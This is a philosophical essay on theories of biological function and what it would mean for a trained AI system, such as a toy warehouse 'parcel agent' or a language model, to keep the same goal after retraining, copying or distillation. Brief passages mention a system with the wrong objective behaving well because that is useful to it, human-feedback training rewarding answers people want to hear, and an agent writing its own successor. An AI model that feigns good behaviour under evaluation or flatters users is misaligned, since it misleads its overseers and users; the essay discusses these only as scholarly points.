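# Biological function and what it means for an AI to keep a goal

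## What functions and goals are, and five cases for testing the theories

Biologists explain the parts of living things by what they are for. The heart, for example, is for pumping blood. Biologists also describe whole animals as pursuing goals. A swallow flies south to reach a warmer climate, and a salmon swims upstream to reach the place where it hatched. Philosophers call both kinds of statement teleological, from the Greek *telos*, meaning an end or goal. They disagree about which facts make such statements true.

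AI developers talk in the same way about the systems they build, which makes the old disagreement a practical one. After they retrain a system following its release, copy it, or let it help build its replacement, they want to know whether it still has the same goal. The answer depends on what it is for a system to have a goal.

Theories of function fall into three families. On etiological accounts, a thing's function comes from its causal history, usually a history of selection. On systemic accounts, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. On dispositional accounts, a thing's functions or goals depend on what it now tends to do, regardless of its past. Proponents of these theories wrote mostly about organisms, so anyone who wants a criterion for AI systems has to derive one from the theories.

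### Function and goal

A function is what a part or trait is for, whereas a goal is an outcome that a whole system is directed towards. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, illustrates the difference with a stag's antlers. One can sensibly ask what antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because they are a structure and goals belong to things that act or unfold. Any trait might have a function, but only some traits, such as behaviour, could have a goal. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach warmer country, that is also the swallow's goal, but the function of a part is not always a function of the whole animal.

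Functions and goals often coincide. The function of a bird's courtship dance is to attract a mate, and that seems to be its goal too. But the philosopher Larry Wright used plankton that follow the light to argue that function and goal can differ. A whole system can also have a function without having a goal. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of AlexNet, a program whose function is to sort images into a thousand categories. It can do this well or badly, just as a heart can pump well or badly, but it doesn't pursue anything. Butlin treats having a function and having a goal as two different ways of being subject to a norm, a standard by which an activity succeeds or fails.

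Okasha questions whether goal-directedness exists independently of observers. Theorists have applied the term to a tadpole's growth into a frog, the control of body temperature, migration and the writing of an article, and he doubts that these processes have much in common. They may only provoke the same reaction in people, who readily see purpose where there is none. He suggests that goal-directedness is a real kind only if the processes share some internal feature, most plausibly a state that represents the outcome. If he is right, a claim that an AI system has kept its goal would need evidence from the system's internals, or else it would partly be a claim about the people observing the system.

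### How an AI system gets its behaviour

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight, and the weights determine which output the network produces for a given input. Training means adjusting the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train general-purpose systems in stages.

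Training begins with a long stage called pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. A language model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same kind of correction to a smaller, chosen set of examples, each pairing an input with a correct output.

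In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system acts and receives a number, the reward, which scores the result without showing what the right action would have been. Its action also changes the situation it faces next, whereas in supervised learning the next example doesn't depend on what the system did with the last one. Butlin thinks this difference determines which systems are agents, because only a reinforcement learner can learn to act for the sake of what the action makes possible later.

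A standard method called Q-learning shows how that happens. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step it shifts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a delivery takes three moves, only the last move earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and all estimates start at zero. For simplicity, suppose also that the system corrects each estimate by the full error. After one delivery, the last move has a value of 1 and the others are still at zero. On the second delivery, the middle move rises to 0.9, because it leads to a situation now worth 1. On the third, the opening move rises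 to 0.81, even though it earns no reward itself. The rule by which the system then picks its actions is its policy.

After training, people can steer a language model with a prompt, which is a set of written instructions added to its input. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The weights are numbers in a file, so anyone who has the file can run as many copies of the model as their hardware allows. Some developers publish their models' weights for download.

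No single stage settles what an AI system ends up pursuing. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) trace the objectives of present-day AI agents to a mixture of pretraining, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on instructions, prompts and accumulated memories. They think no human fully controls or observes this mixture.

### The parcel agent

The running example is a much simpler system called the parcel agent, a network that steers a robot around a warehouse. It takes in camera images and outputs movements. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 each time it set down a parcel in the loading bay and 0 otherwise. Throughout training, a green lamp shone above the bay, and nothing else in the warehouse was green. The trained agent reaches the bay from any starting point and avoids obstacles.

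Reinforcement learners are a fair choice for such an example because artificial ones meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, according to *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*. It is less clear which goal this one has. It may be directed towards getting parcels to the loading bay, getting them to the green light, or doing whatever brings the reward. In training, these always coincided. Living things also rely on stand-ins of this sort, as Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mistakes in action*. Blood has to clot after an injury, but platelets respond to a short sequence of amino acids that reliably marks an injury, and a system that responds to markers is open to mistakes and mimicry. The green light might be a marker for the parcel agent's goal, or it might be the goal itself.

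Someone who asks whether the agent still has "the same goal" a month later could be asking about the goal's content, its strength or its bearer. The content is the outcome the agent aims at. The strength is how hard the agent pursues that outcome, which can change while the outcome stays the same. After an update that penalises battery use, for example, the agent might still head for the bay but abandon any parcel that needs a long detour. The bearer is the system whose goal it is. If the developers load the weights into a second robot, it is unclear whether one agent now has two bodies or two agents have the same aim.

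The bearer is even harder to identify for language models, because one set of weights is used in many conversations at once and a single conversation may move between data centres. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates: the model itself, the hardware running it, the model as it runs in one conversation (a "virtual instance"), a chain of such instances that pass a conversation from one to the next, and the persona the model adopts. They favour virtual instances and two persona-based views, but accept that no single answer may prove clearly correct. Administrators can settle by convention what counts as the same system. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), for example, proposes a new identifier when a system's underlying model changes. Every retrained agent would then formally be a new system, but its owner would know no more about its goals.

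Arbel and colleagues want the law to sort AI agents into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that penalties reach the agent that did the harm. That may be sensible for liability. But if having the same goal is part of what makes something the same agent, then asking whether an agent kept its goal risks becoming trivial, because an agent with a new goal would count as a different agent. We can avoid this problem by asking whether the goal's content is the same separately from whether the agent is the same. A daughter who finishes the house her mother began has the same aim as her mother, though she is a different person. The following sections are about content, and they discuss a goal's strength and bearer only where a theory requires it.

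### Five variations

Each of these cases changes the parcel agent in a different way.

1. Training goes on, but the developers move the reward to another bay. Deliveries to the old bay now earn nothing. Changes of this general kind are routine, since developers often go on fine-tuning their systems after release. The agent drifts, over many small adjustments, from the old destination to the new one.

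2. A second network learns only to copy the agent's outputs. Its developers give it a long record of what the agent saw and did, and train it by supervised learning until it makes the same movements. It has never received a reward, and during its training nothing it did affected what it saw next. Butlin discusses a mimic of this kind. A common industrial technique, distillation, is a close relative: a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

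3. An exact duplicate of the agent arises by chance, with no training. Say that a fault fills a blank memory chip with random digits, and they happen to be the agent's weights. For a network with a million weights of 16 bits each, the odds are one in 2 to the power of 16 million, so nobody need expect it. The case adapts a philosophers' thought experiment about a "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that emerges by accident from a swamp. An ordinary copy of the weights file is different, because it has the numbers it has as a result of the original's training.

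4. The agent writes its own successor. Suppose that its developers have given it the means to write and train software, and that it produces a new system to take over the warehouse. The successor may share none of its weights. It may have learned from a reward that the old agent chose, or follow rules that the old agent wrote down.

5. An update leaves the agent with a picture of the world in which "loading bay" no longer appears. Where it once had an inner state that stood for the bay, it now keeps track of vehicles, time slots and the movement of goods between them. Some of what used to count as the bay falls under one of the new headings, some under another, and some under none.

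The cases separate things that normally go together. The imitator and the chance duplicate behave as the original does but have different pasts. When the reward moves, the past is continuous but the behaviour changes. In the successor case, the old agent's own work links it to the new one. In the last case, the system that is supposed to have the goal no longer contains the terms in which one would state it.

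### Four requirements for a criterion

Comparing how the theories handle these cases requires a standard, and philosophers of biology already use something similar for theories of function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) gives three customary demands: functions should help to explain things, they should differ from lucky side benefits (noses hold up glasses but are not for that), and malfunction should be possible. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) also asks for facts in the world that make function statements true and for a rough fit with how people use the word. Neither list covers keeping a function or a goal through a change. The four requirements below borrow from both lists, but they were made for this comparison and are not an established standard.

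A workable criterion has to identify which goal a system has, because otherwise there is nothing to compare before and after. Okasha thinks theories that define goals by behaviour alone have trouble doing this, since a system's actual behaviour is compatible with many goals. He also thinks that picking out "the" function in a chain of effects is partly a matter of convention, and that the same is probably true of "the" goal, so it would be unreasonable to ask for complete precision. But a criterion that couldn't tell whether the goal is the bay or the lamp would be little help to a warehouse owner when the lamp goes out.

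A system must also be able to fail at a goal it still has. *Irruption Theory* observes that a river that runs dry has not failed at anything, while an animal that cannot find water has. Okasha gives the example of a salmon heading for a home stream that has dried up. Its journey has a goal even though there is no longer anything to reach. The kind of error matters too. *Foundations of human spatial problem solving* distinguishes breaking a rule, which is giving the wrong response to a stimulus whatever happens afterwards, from failing at a goal, which is missing the end state. If the parcel agent's goal were whatever it in fact brings about, a broken wheel that made it leave parcels in the aisle would give it the new goal of leaving them there.

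A theory should also give a verdict on whether a system keeps its function or goal through a change, and this demand does the most to set AI systems apart from the textbook organ. The problem also arises in biology. Feathers may first have spread because they helped in mating displays, later served to keep animals warm, and later still spread further because they made good flight surfaces. Critics of history-based theories complain that they are vague about when a trait gains or loses a function. Retraining raises the same difficulty within days, over thousands of small steps. The verdict can be "yes", "no", "partly" or even "there is no fact of the matter", provided that it follows from the theory and does not depend on who applies it.

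Lastly, people must be able to check the criterion with evidence they can get. This requirement differs from the others because a theory could fail it and still be true. Okasha warns against confusing what makes a process goal-directed with how anyone can tell that it is, but a developer deciding whether to release an updated system needs to know both. Palaeontologists generally cannot recover the selection pressures on extinct animals. Similarly, an outsider who has downloaded an AI system's weights may have no training records, though its developers may have complete ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes good behaviour as an increasingly weak signal as systems become more capable, since a system with the wrong objective may behave well simply because that is useful to it. The parcel agent is too simple to do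 this, but even a thousand faultless deliveries under a lit lamp are no evidence of whether its goal is to reach the bay or the light.

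## Etiological accounts: a goal is what past selection kept the behaviour for

If a thousand good deliveries cannot show what the parcel agent's goal is, we can look at the process that taught it to deliver parcels. Etiological accounts hold that a thing has its function because of how it came to be there, so its history determines its function rather than just providing evidence of it. Philosophers developed this idea for hearts, stripes and tools. Whether it also applies to trained networks depends on how closely learning resembles natural selection. On the most detailed account, the kind of learning determines whether the idea covers goals as well as functions.

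### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

Statements about function seem to explain a thing by something that happens after it. The leading theory of why zebras have stripes is that stripes deter biting flies from landing. But stripes can deter flies only once they exist. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) asks how an effect of the stripes could explain why zebras have them.

In 1973, Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if both X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Godfrey-Smith remarks on how simple this was for its time, since philosophers in the 1960s were used to definitions at least six lines long with four variables. The first condition separates functions from side effects. Pumping blood and thumping are both consequences of a heart's being there, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump.

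But the formula counts too many effects as functions. Christopher Boorse objected in 1976 with a case, retold by Butlin, in which a gas hose leaks and the leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is there because it lets out poisonous gas, and the escape of gas is a consequence of the leak, so by Wright's formula the leak's function is to poison repairers. Hardly anyone would accept that. A leak that let out too little gas to hurt anybody would not be malfunctioning.

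### Selection as the missing condition

In the 1980s Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander narrowed down the kind of "because" that matters. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) summarises a definition on which a thing has a "proper function" F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and if it exists partly because they did. This excludes the leak, which is not a copy of any earlier leak. Most philosophers now call views of this kind selected-effects theories.

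Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, quotes Marc Artiga's recent version of the etiological account. This version requires three things for a biological trait to have the function F: offspring tend to resemble their parents, individuals differ in whether they have a trait that does F, and those with the trait reproduce more, partly because of F. The last condition is needed to exclude features such as the red colour of heart muscle. Red hearts have spread exactly as widely as pumping hearts because they are the same hearts, but the colour did nothing to help them spread, so it has no function.

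This way of defining functions allows for malfunction, because a trait can have a function it cannot perform. Garson explains that a trait's past determines whether it has a function and which one, while its present condition determines whether it can perform that function. Millikan's examples are a diseased heart that cannot pump, a faulty can opener that will not open a can, and a mating display that attracts no mate. Each still has its function because the things it descends from, or the people who made it, had the right success in the past. Similarly, the parcel agent with a broken wheel would keep its function, because the damage would not change its past training.

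A common objection is that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for two centuries before Darwin, so he can hardly have meant anything about natural selection. Millikan accepts this, but thinks her definition survives because it is meant to say what functions are, not what people have in mind when they use the word "function". Chemists similarly define gold as the element with atomic number 79, which was true of the gold people traded long before anyone knew about atoms. On her view, a thing's purpose lies in its history, and present abilities such as well-organised behaviour are a good sign of that purpose. She compares them to the reddening of litmus paper, which is a good sign of acid but isn't what makes something an acid.

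### Functions without reproduction

A neural network in training does not have offspring, so if functions require copying, as they do in Millikan's basic case, it is unclear how training could create functions.

Garson thinks the requirement is arbitrary even in biology. Neurons don't reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do. An infant may find that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and the piercing cry then becomes a habit. In both cases, as with the zebra's stripes, a past effect explains why something is still there, and the thing can later fail to have that effect. These features made the selected-effects theory attractive. On Garson's generalised theory, a trait's function is therefore an activity that made it reproduce more or last longer than its rivals in a population.

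Critics replied that this account seems to give functions to rocks. On a beach, hard rocks last longer than soft ones because of their hardness. It would seem to follow that hardness has the function of resisting erosion and that a rock which crumbles has malfunctioned. Garson first answered that rocks on a beach are not a population, because the members of a population affect each other's chances. His critics then imagined rocks smashing into one another as they roll down a mountain, or grinding together in a tumbler. In the 2024 paper he narrows the definition, so that members of a population must be of the same type and must affect each other's prospects by using shared resources, as animals do at a water hole. Tumbling rocks don't meet this definition, because they damage each other without using up anything the others need.

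Garson doesn't discuss artificial networks, and finding a population inside one takes some interpretation. The best candidates are probably tendencies to act. When the parcel agent comes to a junction, it may have tendencies to turn left and to turn right, but both depend on the same wheels, so it can act on only one. The other tendency then has no chance to produce an action and be rewarded. This looks like competition for a shared resource, though a critic could fairly say that it stretches the biological idea.

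Nicholas Shea's account, which Butlin adopts, avoids this difficulty. Shea lists processes by which a feature can come to persist through its effects, and so acquire the function of producing them, rather than looking for one definition that fits every case. The list includes natural selection and learning from feedback. He includes learning because it too builds complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes. The leaking hose doesn't qualify. A list gives less guidance than a definition about which other processes count, but machine learning is plainly a case of learning from feedback.

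The case for functions in trained networks may not depend on accepting Garson's extension. Millikan allows that a thing can have a "derived" function if a device produced it as a means of carrying out the device's own function. Brandon Conley, one of Garson's critics, uses this to explain how connections in the brain get functions without reproducing. The same reasoning could apply to a trained network, though this is an inference from Millikan's theory. Engineers reuse training programs that have produced successful networks, so the program would have the function of producing them, and the network would get its function from the program.

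A further worry is that training changes weights in a calculated direction, whereas mutation is random. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider this the crucial difference between training and natural selection, but argue that it doesn't matter here because in both it is clear what the process optimises for and what counts as normal or abnormal pursuit of it. That seems right as far as it goes. Selected-effects theories require a feature's past effects to explain why it is present now, and it isn't obvious why the variants would also have to arise at random. Reinforcement learning is the closer parallel to natural selection, because the system tries out actions and which ones it repeats depends on their actual results.

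### From functions of parts to goals of systems

This doesn't yet show that the parcel agent has a goal, because something can have a function without pursuing anything, as a heart does. Butlin (2022) tries to get from functions to goals. He starts with five elements that he thinks selection and learning share whenever they give rise to standards of success. The right-hand column below applies them to the parcel agent.

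| Element | Natural selection | Training the parcel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Something whose features persist or change | a population and its traits | the network and its weights |
| An environment | the habitat | the warehouse |
| Inputs from the environment | the conditions that face each generation | camera images |
| Outputs that affect the environment | what the organisms' traits do | the robot's movements |
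| Feedback that determines which features persist | the number of offspring | the reward and the next image |

Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect, but these elements are enough for functions. When feedback stabilises a feature of a system, that feature has the function of doing whatever caused the feedback to stabilise it. Suppose that certain weights in the parcel agent respond to the edges of shelves, and that training preserved them because the robot then stopped crashing and delivered more parcels. Those weights now have the function of detecting shelf edges. If a smear on the camera lens stops them responding, they are malfunctioning. Butlin adds that every real learning process has a function too, because it comes from either natural selection or a designer. He takes this as a further reason to think that learning processes can set standards.

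Supervised learning has all five elements as well. The image classifier AlexNet contains patterns of activity that correlate with pictures of pandas, and its training preserved the connections that lead from those patterns to the label "panda". This is a problem for Fred Dretske's influential theory of agency, which holds that a system acts if it has learned to produce some behaviour in response to an inner state, and learned this partly because the state correlates with some feature of the world. A bird that has learned to peck at red pellets meets this condition. But Butlin points out that AlexNet meets it too, and AlexNet doesn't seem to be an agent or to pursue anything.

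In his view, AlexNet lacks any sensitivity to instrumental value, the value that an output has because of what it makes possible later. He proposes that a system is an agent only if it selects outputs in response to inputs as a result of learning that uses information about how its outputs lead to new inputs and that serves to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. AlexNet's training was supervised, so its outputs had no effect on later pictures, and the training method would not have taken such effects into account anyway.

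Q-learning does take notice. In the earlier example the system corrected its estimates by the full error at each step. In practice it moves only part of the way, by a fraction called the learning rate, α:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α [R + γ Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Suppose a delivery takes two moves. The robot turns from the corridor into the aisle, then carries the parcel from the aisle into the bay and sets it down, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, with all estimates starting at 0.

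On the first delivery, the turn into the aisle brings no reward and leads to a situation whose best action has an estimated value of 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the estimate for the turn stays at 0. The last move brings the reward, and nothing follows it, so its error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Adding half of that error raises its estimate to 0.5.

On the second delivery the turn still brings no reward, but it now leads to a situation in which the best action has an estimated value of 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and adding half of it raises the estimate for the turn to 0.225. The estimate for the last move rises to 0.75. After a third delivery the two estimates are 0.45 and 0.875, and with further repetition they approach 0.9 and 1.

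Suppose the developers had also offered a reward of 0.2 for turning round and docking at a charger, which would end the episode. The estimate for docking could approach 0.2 but never exceed it. By the end of the second delivery, the estimate for turning into the aisle is already higher, at 0.225, although that turn has never itself earned a reward. A system that learned only from immediate rewards would leave its estimate for the aisle turn at 0 and choose the charger.

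So the agent makes the turn because turns like it led to deliveries. For Butlin, this explanation requires a goal as well as a function, because it covers a sequence of actions and their results over a whole episode, and only the whole system goes through episodes. A group of weights that detects shelf edges, for example, does not make deliveries. On his account, all and only agents have goals in this sense.

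The learning can be sensitive to later consequences in more than one way. Some systems learn a model of their environment and use it to predict several steps ahead before they act. Others record the total reward that followed each action and average the totals. Butlin counts both as agents. He excludes a robot that follows a programmed route through a maze because it learned none of its moves, even though each one makes the next possible. He also excludes most systems for "bandit" problems, in which the learner must find out which of several levers gives the most reward, because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation in which the system chooses the next.

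Developers often stop training a system once it performs well enough, then deploy it with fixed weights. On Butlin's account, the parcel agent would keep its goal after this, even though it could no longer learn. He argues that an output is an action because of the process that led to it, and a frozen system still acts as it does because of what its outputs achieved in training. In his view, systems become agents gradually, as learning accounts for more of their behaviour, and they remain agents when the learning ends. The same reasoning commits him to denying agency to the imitator and to a newly formed swampman.

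Butlin considers basing agency instead on what happens inside the system just before it acts, such as a piece of reasoning. He objects that this would miss the difference between AlexNet and DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning. Neither reasons much before it produces an output, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons. This objection is persuasive only to readers who already agree that DQN is an agent and AlexNet isn't. Butlin acknowledges that he hasn't tested his account on animals in any detail, and he doesn't mean it to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

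### What training gives a language model

Butlin applied his test to language models in 2022, using GPT-3 and PaLM as examples, and concluded that pretraining alone doesn't make them agents. A model trains on text that already exists, so its prediction of one word doesn't affect which word comes next. The model therefore cannot learn to choose a word for the sake of what it leads to. When people later use it to write a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so some foresight would be useful, but nothing in its training could have taught it any.

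This conclusion still holds for pretraining, but it no longer describes the models most people use, because developers now train their leading models extensively with reinforcement learning after pretraining. Butlin mentioned an early case, InstructGPT, only in passing.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that pretraining and training on human feedback give a model different tasks. He starts from Shea's idea that a system's successes are the outcomes that stabilised its behaviour in the past. Pretraining favours likely continuations, whether or not they are true. In training on human feedback, reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences and scores new answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn higher scores. Because the reviewers judge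 qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, the meaning of an answer affects whether the model goes on giving answers like it.

Williams illustrates the difference by imagining that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard yet and most people still write "Warsaw". A model that has had only pretraining succeeds at its task when it says that the capital is Warsaw, because that is still the most likely next word, whereas a model whose training rewarded true answers fails when it gives the same answer.

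Williams describes both tasks as things the whole model does, and he doesn't separate functions from goals as Butlin does. On Butlin's theory, predicting the next word would be a function of the pretrained model but not a goal. Whether human feedback adds a goal is harder to say. Each word of an answer shapes what can follow, and the score arrives at the end, so the model could learn to choose early words for their later effects. But one could also treat the whole answer as a single action, which would make the training a kind of bandit problem. Butlin's remarks on translation programs seem to support this second view. Some of these programs compare many possible sentences before choosing one, but he denies that this makes them agents, because they don't choose the sentence for its effect on future inputs.

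The case is clearer when developers train a model on long tasks, such as repairing a program. The model runs a command, reads the result, chooses another and receives a reward if the repair works. Its outputs change its later inputs, and the reward depends on the whole sequence. If training credits the early commands for the reward, the model meets Butlin's conditions as fully as the parcel agent does. He didn't discuss such training, so this is an inference from his theory, but it means many current systems would count as having goals.

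Later training also doesn't erase the functions that pretraining created. A model may contain parts that training preserved because they predicted what people usually write, and these may conflict with a later tendency to give correct answers. Garson's theory allows for such conflicts. He suggests that the brain's reward system may have evolved to make animals pursue food and sex, and may then acquire, within one person's life, the function of pursuing cocaine at the expense of both. Harriet Fagerberg objects that the theory produces contradictory standards, but this doesn't trouble Garson, because selection at different levels creates the same conflicts in the traditional theory.

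Williams is right that the meaning of an answer matters to training on reviewers' feedback, but it doesn't follow that this training always keeps answers because they are true. Reviewers reward answers that seem good to them. Goldstein and Levinstein describe this stage, somewhat harshly, as training models to tell people what they want to hear. Where reviewers can't tell a true answer from a plausible one, both earn the same score, so the training keeps answers for their plausibility.

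### Are functions causes or effects?

All these theories explain present functions by past effects. In *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) think this gets the order wrong. Two of their four criticisms apply mainly to what they call "bare" versions of the theory, which count any inherited effect as a function. Such versions cannot separate a trait's proper function from its incidental uses or explain why the heart's colour has no function. A theory that includes Artiga's last condition can exclude the heart's colour, because redness never helped hearts to spread.

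The other two criticisms apply to every version, including Garson's. Natural selection does no physical work. Like a sieve, it lets some things through and holds others back but makes none of them. Organisms do the work when they build tissue, find food, keep warm and reproduce, and they have to produce more variants than will survive before selection can act. García-Valdecasas and Deacon conclude that selection presupposes functions and so cannot create them. Early hearts had to be useful before selection could favour them, and explaining their function by still earlier selection starts a regress. García-Valdecasas and Deacon propose instead to define function by the work that an organism does at each moment to hold off its own decay.

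The sieve is a good description of reinforcement learning too, because a reward doesn't itself move the robot. Before the parcel agent's first delivery, every estimate was 0 and there was nothing to reinforce, so selection did not help produce that delivery. The robot presumably reached the bay by chance.

But the example also shows where a selected-effects theorist can stop the regress. The first delivery produced a reward, and it didn't need a function to do so. The reward made the robot more likely to repeat the moves that led to it. When the robot later repeats those moves, it does so partly because of that earlier effect, and from then on the moves have a function. An early heart could likewise have moved fluid around an animal's body and helped it survive without yet being *for* anything. Selection needs useful effects to work on, and it can turn effects that have no function into functions.

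The objection that selection contributes nothing fails for a related reason. Selected-effects theorists are explaining why animals have hearts, which is a question about ancestors, rather than how a heart pumps, which is a question about muscle and energy. Garson says explicitly that past selection only partly explains why a trait is present today. Rama reports that Neander took functions to explain why a trait persists rather than how it first arose. Rama partly agrees with the critics. He thinks organisms' own activity helps determine what selection favours, and that a selected-effects theory should take this into account.

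This reply implies that a trait has no function when it first appears, however useful it is. *Selection is Inescapable*, a defence of selected effects published by Brains Blog, attributes the opposite view to Dong and Piccinini, who hold that new mutations and newly invented tools are clearly functional although nothing has yet selected them. The selected-effects theorist has to say that such things are useful but do not yet have the kind of function that comes from selection. A new tool is the easier case, since its function can derive from the inventor's purpose. Another difficulty, which matters more for AI, is that if a function is a fact about the past, it does not itself cause anything in the present. The parcel agent's current weights and camera image are enough to determine its next movement. Its history explains why it has those weights, but someone who wants to know what it will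 do in a new warehouse may reasonably be more interested in the weights themselves.

### The criterion for keeping a goal

Butlin reaches a conclusion about freezing a trained system but doesn't state a general test for when a goal survives a change, though his theory and the selected-effects theory behind it together imply one. A system has the same goal before and after a change if, at both times, it behaves as it does because learning that was sensitive to later consequences retained that behaviour for producing the same outcome. A simpler test applies to parts, which keep their function as long as the same past effect explains why they are there.

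On this account, freezing the weights doesn't change the goal, because it doesn't change the history of the behaviour. Nor does a broken wheel or a smeared lens, though the agent now fails at the goal it still has. If the developers copy the weights file into a second robot, that robot has a goal with the same content, because the same deliveries in the same training explain why it moves as it does. An update that makes the agent faster or slower needn't change the goal if the old deliveries still explain where the agent goes.

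If the training starts to reward something different, however, new results begin to explain the behaviour and the old ones gradually stop explaining it. The criterion does not yet specify how recent the relevant selection must be or how finely to describe the outcome. The level of detail matters when a lit lamp, a loading bay and a reward always occurred together.

The criterion mostly calls for evidence about training. Developers would need to know what earned the reward, which situations the system encountered, and whether training credited earlier actions for later results. They usually have records of all this. They could also watch the robot, but for Millikan its behaviour would be a sign of its goal, and the training records would bear more directly on what gives it that goal.

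## Systemic accounts: a goal is the part something plays in the whole

On systemic accounts, a part's function depends on what it contributes to the whole, regardless of how it got there. Someone who downloads the parcel agent's weights without its training records cannot apply the etiological criterion, but they can examine the network to find out which parts respond to shelf edges, which parts drive the wheels, and how the first affect the second.

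### Cummins's functional analysis

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that a thing's function explains why it is there only if someone put it there on purpose. He thought most philosophers had missed this, because they assumed that a biologist who states the heart's function is explaining why animals have hearts. A sundial has a pointer because its maker wanted a shadow to fall on the dial. But suppose the "pointer" is really a piece of stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. The stone's function is now to show the time, but that doesn't explain why it is there.

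Cummins also gave a biological example, the contractile vacuole, which expels the water that seeps into freshwater protozoans (single-celled organisms). Marine protozoans have the same structure, although water tends to seep out of them. The explanation for the vacuole's presence is almost certainly the same in both, so Cummins concluded that it cannot be that the vacuole expels water. An organism has a vacuole because its genes specify one. Natural selection can remove organisms whose genes serve them badly, but it cannot change the genes an organism has.

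This argument has less force against trained networks than against organisms. During training, the results of the parcel agent's movements change the weights of its own network, whereas Cummins said selection never changes a genetic plan in this way. His positive proposal is unaffected because it concerns the separate question of how a system manages to do what it does.

An investigator chooses a capacity of the system and breaks it down into simpler capacities of the parts and the way those parts are organised to produce it. Each worker on an assembly line can do many things, but their function on the line is whichever task explains how the line makes its product. If the line makes several products, a worker's skill may matter to one of them and not to another.

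Put more exactly, a part x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an analysis of how s can do G, if two conditions hold:

- x is able to do F in s;
- the analysis adequately explains how s can do G, and does so partly by citing x's ability to do F.

For the heart, G is carrying food, oxygen and waste around the body, and F is pumping. The investigator can then analyse pumping in the same way, and continue until only ordinary physiology is left.

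The definition doesn't mention survival. Cummins wrote that if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, their wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly. A part also doesn't have to be indispensable to have a function. A person's left kidney has the function of cleaning the blood even though the right one could manage alone. Likewise, if researchers switched off one of two groups of units that detect shelf edges in a robot's network and the robot still steered well, they could not conclude that the group had no function.

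### A goal as a part in choosing

Cummins's definition applies to parts, and to a whole organism only as part of something larger, such as a hive. It doesn't cover what it means for a system to have a goal. One can extend it to do so, though Cummins didn't, by analysing the system's capacity to choose its own actions. On this extension, a system has an outcome as its goal if some state inside it represents that outcome and plays the following part in planning and choice. The system compares the expected results of its actions with that state and prefers actions that bring it closer to the outcome. It keeps the state constant while it changes its plan, and it stops when its situation matches the state.

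Suppose the parcel agent contains a group of units that encodes a place on a map of the warehouse. Other units estimate where each possible movement would take the robot, and the network picks the movement that brings the robot nearest to the encoded place. When the robot reaches that place, it lowers the parcel. That group of units sets the robot's destination, and the place it encodes is the agent's goal. If someone changed the units to encode the charger's location, the robot would take its parcels there.

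The agent might not contain anything like this. Cummins mentions that the psychologist John Watson explained the ability to run a maze as a chain of conditioned responses, each triggered by the previous one or by something met on the way. A network could get around the warehouse in the same way, with a learned movement for each camera image and no state that represents where the movements lead. It would have the capacity to deliver parcels, but on this version of the theory it would have no goal. Butlin considers how the agent learned, and on that basis it could still have one.

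### What speaks for this account

The main advantage of a systemic account is that it doesn't depend on a system's history. The chance duplicate has the same goal as the original because the same states play the same roles in both. The imitator has that goal if learning to copy gave it a destination state, but not if it learned only which movement goes with which image. Someone with only the weights could in principle settle both cases.

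The account also fits the way researchers study networks. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) describes how researchers in explainable AI (XAI) divide a network into components with specialised roles. Single units are often poor candidates for such components, so researchers also work with larger structures such as circuits. They often find roles that the designers didn't anticipate. This is consistent with Cummins's account, which lists complex computers among the things whose real and intended functions may diverge.

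A story in *Making AI Intelligible* by Cappelen and Dever (2021) illustrates the need for such an analysis. A bank refuses a woman called Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. The bank shows her the network's wiring, which has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, and tells her that the designers trained it to match human assessors' scores in millions of old cases. Neither fact explains why she got 550. She points to a unit in the middle whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that means about her, and the bank replies that it means nothing by itself.

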